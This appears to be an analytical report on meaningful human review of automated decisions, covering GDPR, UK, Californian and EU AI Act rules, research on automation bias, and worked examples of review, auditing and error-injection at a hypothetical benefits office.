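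The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* timetable schedules the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called it "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

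### Rules that describe the reviewer's job

California has written the most specific definition of human involvement, in privacy regulations whose duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses, not to public offices. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
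- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If any of these is missing, the technology counts as replacing human decision-making. For significant decisions, the business must then notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

Some of the reviews described earlier would fail these conditions. An adviser in a Polish job centre whose manager forbade overrides had no authority to change the decision. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening a file, as former Cigna employees described, did not analyse any other information. The first condition is harder to apply. A reviewer at the benefits office may know that a score of 4 means a refusal but not that the formula ignores medical bills, and the definition doesn't make clear whether that is enough to "interpret" the score.

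The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. An organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

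Adding a reviewer does not avoid these duties, although it might avoid Article 22. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that a system for recruitment or performance evaluation may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. But the AI Act covers only AI, and a score based on rules written entirely by people probably doesn't count as AI. The benefits office's three-fact formula would therefore probably fall outside Article 14 but not Article 22.

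Article 14's duties were due to apply to such systems from August 2026. A 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | Start date | What it requires of the reviewer | If review is only nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all the relevant information | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
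| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | A meaningful part in taking the decision | The organisation must provide the safeguards |
| California's regulations | 1 January 2027 | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other information, and authority | The business must give notice and usually an opt-out |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for benefits and recruitment | Understanding of the system's limits, awareness of automation bias, and power to override or stop it | The organisation may be in breach of the Act |

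None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A reviewer at the benefits office who spends 15 minutes on each file and is free to change the outcome would probably satisfy all of them, even though 40% of the wrong recommendations get through. The tests concern the reviewer's powers and conduct, so a reviewer can meet them without being good at finding errors.

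### What the ICO found among employers

Many organisations don't even reach that standard. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that on 31 March 2026 the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers on automated recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the main finding that many employers using automated recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, but there was often no meaningful human involvement.

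An employer can make this mistake in good faith. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 100 and picks ten people to interview. A person chose everyone who got an interview, but nobody looked at the other 900 applications. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* explains that the ICO wants to read "decision" broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome". Each of the 900 rejections could therefore count as a solely automated decision.

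Nobody reviewed the rejected applications, and because the employer believes somebody did, it doesn't tell the applicants that they can ask for a human to intervene.

Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the economy, and they may not be typical. But the ICO compared what the employers said about their tools with how they used them, which a survey can't do.

The ICO's impact assessment for the draft guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), relies mainly on surveys. It cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, 67% said they check them significantly and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO takes this as evidence that oversight varies widely. The figures are self-reported, cover AI in general rather than decisions about people, and don't show whether the checks found anything.

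The assessment also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, although 10% of large ones did. It suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement, so organisations call them decision support. But the recruitment findings give reason to doubt that label, so the true figure may be higher.

### Green's case against relying on review

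Clearer guidance might persuade employers to have a competent person review every recommendation, but Ben Green argues that this would still not protect people. The published version of his survey covers 41 policy documents.

Green sorts the policies into three groups. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The first kind is easy to avoid with a nominal reviewer, and has no effect on the many public systems in which a person already makes the final decision. The second assumes that people override algorithms for good reasons, although most of the research he reviews found that overrides made decisions worse.

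The third group comes closest to the current legal tests. Green found that none of those policies defined "meaningful", but that together they implied three requirements. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. He objects that being able to disagree doesn't help if people override badly, that explanations have generally not made people better at spotting errors, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

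California has since supplied the missing definition, but its three conditions are close to the ones that Green had already criticised. The definition makes it easier to tell whether a business has complied, without making it any more certain that compliance prevents mistakes.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes poor algorithms acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that must not change any.

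The promise of human review can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than the technology, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the officer who used it.

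### Justifying the algorithm and the oversight in advance

Green proposes making the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight it plans.

The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, as some critics say of police facial recognition. If it isn't, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People should by default make decisions that need a lot of discretion, and the agency would have to show through rigorous research that a trustworthy algorithm helps them. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in these decisions. At the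 benefits office, working out whether rent exceeds half of income needs little discretion, while judging hardship needs a lot.

The agency would then test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. If the tests went well, the agency would publish the report for approval by the public or an elected body. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

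Even a small trial before launch could show the benefits office that flagged claims need a full reassessment rather than an automatic reversal. But reviewers may be more careful when they know researchers are watching, and after years with the system they may lose skills they still had during the trial. An elected council might not have the expertise to notice a weak test, or might approve one because it wants the savings.

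The AI Act goes a small part of the way towards Green's proposal. Before first using a high-risk system, most public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. But they don't have to provide evidence that the oversight works or get the public's approval.

### Why individual review still matters

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the judge in the Dane County trial made better bail decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. In both places, people could use information that the score left out.

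Individual review can also catch errors that institutional oversight can't. Suppose 300 of the benefits office's 500 wrong recommendations come from giving too little weight to a child, and the other 200 come from clerks' mistakes and unusual circumstances. A test before launch could find the pattern in the 300, but it couldn't find a wrong rent figure that a clerk types later. At their usual hit rate, reviewers would catch 120 of the other 200.

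Human review also matters for accountability. A published justification explains why the office adopted its formula, but a refused family needs to know why it got nothing. An official who has considered the claim can explain that, and a tribunal can question the explanation. Green's worry about scapegoats still applies, but the remedy is to make managers who allow only ten minutes for a file share responsibility with the reviewers for what they miss. Removing the reviewers would leave the family with nobody who had considered its case.

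A right to be heard has value even when it doesn't change the outcome, because it lets people put their case to someone who can act on it. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. He doesn't want to abolish human oversight, and objects mainly to using it as an excuse for a bad algorithm. He is right to object, because a reviewer who listens to one claimant's account of her medical bills doesn't help other families whose bills the formula leaves out and whose reviewers never ask about them.

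The timing of the hearing also matters. If it comes only after a refusal, the claimant has to know she can ask for it and has to manage without the money while she waits. A hearing before the decision avoids this but takes more work, because the benefits office would have to write to everyone it proposes to refuse, say which facts it used, and wait for a reply before a reviewer decides.

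## What competent review requires in practice

Suppose the benefits office writes to every claimant it proposes to refuse, and one of them objects. She has an income of £1,500 a month, a child and £140 in savings. The clerk recorded her rent as £675, or 45% of her income, so her score is 4 and the system recommends refusing her claim. She replies that she is two months behind on her rent.

A reviewer could look at the 4, confirm that 45% is less than half, and refuse her within five minutes, but a careful review takes about an hour.

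### One disputed claim

The reviewer first reads the whole file, which takes him 45 minutes, while the screen hides the recommendation. This keeps him from relying on a summary, in which a clerk or a language model has already chosen which facts to include. In the tenancy agreement he finds a service charge of £105 a month, which the scheme's rules count as rent.

He then spends two minutes writing down his provisional view that the award should be made, because housing takes £780 of £1,500, a child lives there and savings are almost nil. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) gives anchoring as the reason for asking people to decide before they see a recommendation. He has to write the view down because a reviewer with only a rough opinion can easily persuade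 himself afterwards that he agreed with the system all along.

Next he opens the recommendation and spends four minutes checking its inputs. The breakdown, "rent 0, child 2, savings 2", shows that his assessment differs from the system's only on the rent. The clerk typed in the basic rent and left out the service charge. The correct share is 52%, which makes the score 7. The breakdown also keeps him from counting her empty savings account twice.

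He spends another four minutes looking for relevant facts not included in the score. Her bank statements show £90 a month in medical bills. She no longer needs these to qualify, but if her rent really had been 45% of her income, they might have been the only reason to depart from the recommendation. He also looks for facts that count against her, such as a lodger who pays part of the rent, because looking only for reasons to pay would lead to different mistakes.

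The reviewer takes two minutes to decide. He asks whether the award follows from the scheme's test of hardship, and whether he would decide the same way for anyone else with the same facts. He asks the second question to avoid being inconsistent or accepting a refusal because it fits a stereotype.

Finally, he spends three minutes writing his reasons, which he would have to do even if he agreed with the system. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that organisations may demand more justification for disagreeing than for agreeing, and that in a busy office this can quietly turn a recommendation into the decision. A tired reviewer has a reason to agree if he can do so with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree.

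A useful note on a refusal gives reasons that an auditor can check, which "Agree with system" does not. It might read "Rent 38% on tenancy agreement and May payslip; savings £4,100; no other large costs in three months of statements." Specific reasons, unlike a standard sentence pasted into every file, also help an organisation prove that review took place. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, reported its regulator's concern that human involvement after automated selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority had not been able to show that it was.

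The careful review takes as long as an unaided assessment, so the office has time for it only on claims that somebody has disputed or flagged. The table compares it with a version that fits into the usual 15 minutes.

| Step | What it guards against | Disputed claim | Routine claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence | Relying on a wrong or incomplete summary | 45 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Record a provisional view | Anchoring on the recommendation | 2 | 1 |
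| See the recommendation and check its inputs | Data entry errors, counting a fact twice | 4 | 2 |
| Look for facts the score lacks | Unusual cases and gaps in the formula | 4 | 3 |
| Decide | Inconsistency and stereotypes | 2 | 1 |
| Write reasons | Approval without thought | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 60 | 15 |

The routine version works only if the screen links directly to the page behind each fact. The reviewer would probably still find the service charge, because it is in the tenancy agreement, but could easily miss the medical bills. Anything that doesn't fit is a reason to flag the claim for the full hour. Each minute added to the routine version would take the office another 167 hours a month.

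### What the organisation must supply

This reviewer could correct the mistake because he had the tenancy agreement, knew what the formula counted and was allowed to change the outcome. His employer controls all three. Two European data protection bodies have set out what employers should provide.

The EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026 for EU institutions to use in assessing themselves. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addresses similar topics, mainly through questions for the people who design and carry out reviews. The authority issued it as a consultation draft in March 2025 and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

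| What reviewers need | EDPS | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions | Enough time for the kind of decision, with no fixed minimum; a warning about daily targets |
| Authority to override | A written power to override and controls that are easy to reach | Freedom to override without punishment for mistakes, in practice as well as on paper |
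| Subject knowledge | Defined competences, and periodic tests of decisions made without the system | Ability to decide without the algorithm, or a team that combines the necessary skills |
| Knowledge of the algorithm's errors | Training on its limits, with exercises based on known failures | Knowledge of how often it errs, which inputs matter most and which groups it flags more |
| Source material | Decisions that reviewers can trace to their grounds | Access to the algorithm's data and to other relevant facts, with a way to correct mistakes |
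| A route to report patterns | Analysis of all overrides, and a search for root causes after failures | Changes to the algorithm and the process in response to reviewers' feedback |
| Power to suspend the system | "Stop-the-line" authority without risk of reprisal | A duty on the organisation to adjust the process when monitoring shows a problem |

Both bodies offer these as good practice. Neither document estimates how many errors each measure prevents, and the EDPS states that its checklist is not a formal test of compliance.

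A workload limit and a productivity target can be the same number and still have opposite effects. With 15-minute reviews and the usual reassessments, a reviewer at the benefits office gets through about 18 claims in a six-hour day. If 18 is the maximum, the reviewer can spend longer on a difficult file and leave the remaining claims for the next day, but if it is the minimum, the extra time has to be taken from the other claims.

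Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how targets can undermine review. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported and issued debt notices where they differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because management valued the number of notices over their accuracy. The staff had the formal power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so, but they had no incentive to use that power.

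Staff at Polish job centres had reason to fear correcting the system's profiles. Their handbook told them that the system would record every change they made. According to research that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, an adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Recording overrides is sensible, and the EDPS asks for it. But if managers question only the reviewers who override the system, reviewers will learn to agree with it, so managers should examine a sample of agreements just as closely.

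Reviewers also need to know how to correct the errors they find. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who receives an alert about a poorly performing employee and sees at once that it is about the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing the record. At the benefits office, a reviewer who can only choose between "accept" and "override" might pay this claimant correctly but leave the wrong rent in the system, which would lower her score again the next time she applies.

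The EDPS asks organisations to hide sensitive data that reviewers don't need, which protects claimants' privacy but could conflict with another of its requests. Medical bills are sensitive, and a designer who knows that the formula ignores them might conclude that reviewers don't need them. The office should therefore base what it hides on the scheme's test of hardship rather than on the score's inputs.

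Patterns of error are hard for one reviewer to see. In the earlier example, the formula wrongly refused 300 of 400 similar households because it gave too little weight to a child. Reviewers flag 185 of these claims a month, but each of the 30 reviewers flags only about six. A reviewer might mention the problem to a colleague and move on. If reviewers recorded a short reason code with each flag, a manager could see all 185 together.

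### Deciding first and forced reflection

The evidence is mixed on whether recording a provisional view is an effective safeguard. It is one of several measures called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgement to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

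The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), gave 199 people recommendations from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the recommendation, some had to wait for it and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong recommendations less often than people who simply received an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who like effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") also benefited more than others. An office that introduced such designs might therefore get the largest improvement from reviewers who were already inclined to check.

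Recording a judgment before seeing the algorithm's may add little time. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or recording their own first. Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task. It made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

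That result suggests that deciding first makes people more likely to disagree rather than better at spotting errors. If it raised the benefits office's hit rate from 60% to 73% and its false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, then each month reviewers would catch about 65 more errors and the office would spend about 540 more hours reassessing flagged claims.

Deciding before seeing a recommendation can also make a good one useless. The child welfare teams in Douglas County formed an opinion before they looked at the score, and the researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score. If the score was better than the teams' judgment, they made little use of it. Forming a provisional view first protects the claimant only if the reviewer treats a disagreement with the recommendation as a reason to re-examine both.

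Forced reflection has also failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the earlier result. The paper also cites a test in which people saw only part of the AI's solution and had to finish it themselves. They followed fewer wrong answers than people who got no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution did better still.

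Some of these designs may fail because they make people think about only one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that the designs hold back the recommendation but still explain only the machine's choice. A reviewer who has to spend two minutes studying the case for a refusal may not have considered the case for an award. A better prompt at the benefits office might ask the reviewer for the strongest fact on each side. Answering it would take a minute or two, but nobody has tested it on benefits claims.

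### Training, confidence displays and second reviewers

Training people about automation bias helps with some errors and not others. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training that dealt specifically with automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no better at noticing events the aid had failed to report. The equivalent at the benefits office would be reviewers who learn to question a suspicious 4 but still don't look for medical bills.

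Training, however, takes little time, since a single three-hour session for all 30 reviewers uses 90 hours in total. General warnings seem to do little to help reviewers notice omissions, so the session should include files where the recommendation leaves out something important, and reviewers should learn afterwards what they missed. The EDPS's exercises based on known failures could serve this purpose.

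Reviewers also need to keep the skill of assessing a claim from scratch. The EDPS and the Dutch authority recommend that reviewers regularly decide some claims without the algorithm. If each reviewer did this for four claims a month, the extra 45 minutes per claim would total 90 hours a month across the office. The office would also get 120 independent assessments a month to compare with the algorithm's recommendations on the same claims.

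Confidence displays show how certain a model is about its recommendation, often as a percentage. The EDPS asks for them, and they take seconds to read. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict whether somebody earned more than a set amount. A confidence score helped participants judge when to trust the AI but did not make the final predictions more accurate. A low confidence score helps only if the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

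A confidence display can also mislead when the input is wrong. If the clerk leaves out £105 and enters the rent as £675, the model cannot detect the omission and may report high confidence in the refusal. Before adding a display, the office should test whether about nine in ten of the recommendations marked "90%" are correct. Even if they are, the figure describes a group of claims and may be badly wrong for a claim with a faulty input.

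Adding a second reviewer takes more staff time than any other remedy. Suppose the second reviewer checks the 9,225 claims that the first let through, with the same hit and false alarm rates. If the two miss errors independently, the second catches 120 of the remaining 200. The checks take 2,306 hours and the reassessments another 571, or about 24 hours for each extra error caught, compared with about 11 in the first review. If their misses overlap and the second reviewer catches only 60, each extra error caught takes 47 hours.

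Skitka and colleagues give some reason to expect overlap. In their experiment, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Crew members worked side by side, whereas the EDPS recommends independent reviewers, with a set procedure for settling disagreements, and only for high-stakes decisions. At the benefits office, that might mean refusals where a family faces eviction, with the second reviewer starting from the documents and not seeing the first one's conclusion.

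### Three months of oversight work

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, so they don't show what happens when review becomes somebody's job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

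The tutors had a lot of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they called the work repetitive, "boring" and "like a chore". Their main complaint was that they didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They mentioned the work less and less in their weekly meetings.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, receive comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

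Tutors liked choosing conversations and sharing them, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. They praised the sharing feature for creating a sense of community, but all but one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before. They still doubted that their feedback mattered, probably because the researchers had used it to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a system that doesn't respond to what reviewers report.

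With eight tutors and no comparison group, the study can't show how much each change helped. It also measured how people felt about the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. More satisfied reviewers may stay in the job and pay closer attention, but that is an assumption.

The filter was popular with tutors but would be risky at the benefits office. Tutors used it to find the conversations that interested them most, which did little harm because nobody needed to read every one. A reviewer who chose claims this way would leave the dull ones to someone else or unreviewed, and dull claims can also contain errors, such as a wrong rent figure. The office could easily apply the other lesson by telling reviewers each month which patterns they had reported and what the policy staff had changed as a result.

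### Auditing accepted claims

The override rate is easy to count, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists it among the measures in the final Dutch guidance. The draft guidance rightly treats it only as a starting point for further investigation, because a higher rate is as hard to interpret as the near-zero rate in Poland.

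Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and each overrides 300. In the first office, 270 of the overrides are right. It corrects 270 errors and adds 30, which leaves 260 wrong results. In the second, only 60 are right and the other 240 introduce new errors, which leaves 680 wrong results, more than if nobody had reviewed anything. Both offices have an override rate of 3%. If managers set a target for that rate, an office could meet it by overriding recommendations at random.

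To find the errors that reviewers miss, an organisation has to reassess a random sample of the claims they accepted. The auditor should work from the whole file without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, since either could influence the audit. The EDPS suggests sampling a set share of decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.

The precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of claims checked, so the percentage checked is a poor guide to what the audit can show. A 10 per cent audit covers only 20 claims at a small office with 200. At the benefits office, it covers 1,000 claims and takes 1,000 hours, the work of more than eight reviewers.

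Auditing a sample of 300 accepted claims would take 300 of the office's 325 spare hours. If the auditors found six errors, the best estimate would be that 2% of accepted claims are wrong. At 95% confidence, the true share could be from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 70 to 400 missed errors a month. Since reviewers catch 300 a month, their hit rate could be between 43% and 82%. The office can narrow this range by combining samples from several months, provided that neither the algorithm nor the procedure changes in between.

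Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a share q of claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, an organisation needs a sample so large that a clean result would have at most a 5% chance at that rate:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small. The figure of 352 clean audits from Lijo comes from this rule.

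| Claimed error rate | Clean audits needed | Share of the office's monthly reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 2% |
| Below 2% | 149 | 4% |
| Below 1% | 299 | 8% |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 17% |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 83% |

A supplier who claims an error rate below 0.1% after 100 successful tests has shown only that it is probably below 3%. If the audit finds one error, supporting a claim of "below 1%" takes about 475 claims, instead of the 299 needed with no errors. The office has to choose in advance the sample size and the number of errors it will allow. If it kept auditing after each failure until the numbers looked good, it would approve suppliers' claims too often.

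The claims must also be a random sample of the ones the statement covers. An audit of all accepted claims might include few refusals and so provide little evidence about them, which is why a separate promise about refusals needs its own random sample of 299 refusals. A new version of the algorithm also needs a new audit.

The same auditors should reassess a random sample of overrides, mixed in with the accepted claims so that they can't tell which is which. The office can then report the share of overrides that were right, separately for refusals that became awards and awards that became refusals. It should also compare groups of claimants, because review can be good on average but poor for some groups.

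Claimants' confidence is no substitute for these measurements. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looked for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought the decision-maker was more capable and more benevolent when a person worked with the algorithm than when the algorithm worked alone. They were judging a description and had no evidence of how well the person checked, so an office could gain the same trust even if its reviewer caught no errors.

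### Inserting known errors

Audits find missed errors slowly. An office can estimate the hit rate faster by inserting errors on purpose and counting how many the reviewers flag. The EDPS calls these "anomaly injections", and the Dutch authority compares them to mystery shopping. If the benefits office inserted 50 errors and reviewers flagged 30, the estimated hit rate would be 60%, with a 95% range from 45% to 74%. The reviews would take 12.5 hours, plus the time to prepare the files.

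Test files with planted errors should describe invented claimants. If they describe real ones, the office must hold the decision until somebody has corrected the file. The errors should also resemble real mistakes. A rent of £67,500 is much easier to spot than a missing service charge, and a test full of obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are. Errors that auditors have found in accepted claims make the best models, since one person has already missed them.

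Fifty errors among 30 reviewers is fewer than two each, far too few to judge anyone individually. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. The office could avoid both problems by reporting results only for the whole team and explaining the missed errors to everyone.

Inserted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but scattering a few through the month probably isn't enough. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare items, and most failed. But people did better on rare items, without feedback, after a short practice period in which the items were common and they immediately learned whether they were right.

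The benefits office could give each reviewer ten prepared files a month, five of them wrong, and show the correct answer after each one. This would take 75 hours in total. The office would have to keep these results separate from its estimate of the hit rate, because reviewers who know that half the files are wrong will search harder than usual.

The office could also use inserted errors to test a remedy before adopting it. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, could record a provisional view while the others worked as before. The office would need about 200 inserted errors in each group, or 100 hours of review, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 73%. It would have to compare the groups' false alarms on ordinary claims as well, since the published experiments suggest that false alarms might also rise.

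### Deciding when to stop

Measurements are little use unless somebody can act on them. DLA Piper advises organisations to decide who can pause a system and how quickly. The EDPS goes further and would let operators halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault. It also advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, but it doesn't define "frequent", so the benefits office would have to choose its own limit.

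At the system's present error rate, a monthly audit of 300 accepted claims would find six or seven mistakes. If that rate stayed the same, the audit would find 13 or more only about once in five years, so 13 would be a reasonable point at which to suspend the system while somebody investigates. Even if the error rate doubled, the audit would reach 13 in only about half of the months, so reviewers who notice a pattern need to be able to report it without waiting for the audit.

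If the office suspended the recommendation for every claim, its 30 reviewers could assess only 3,600 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each month. Managers facing that backlog will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the warning, so the office needs a smaller step that it has the staff to take. It could suspend the recommendation only for the 400 households with a child, low savings and rent below half of their income, and assess those claims in full. This would take 115 hours more than the usual review. The office has 25 hours left after the monthly audit, so it would need most of one extra reviewer's time until the policy staff corrected the formula.
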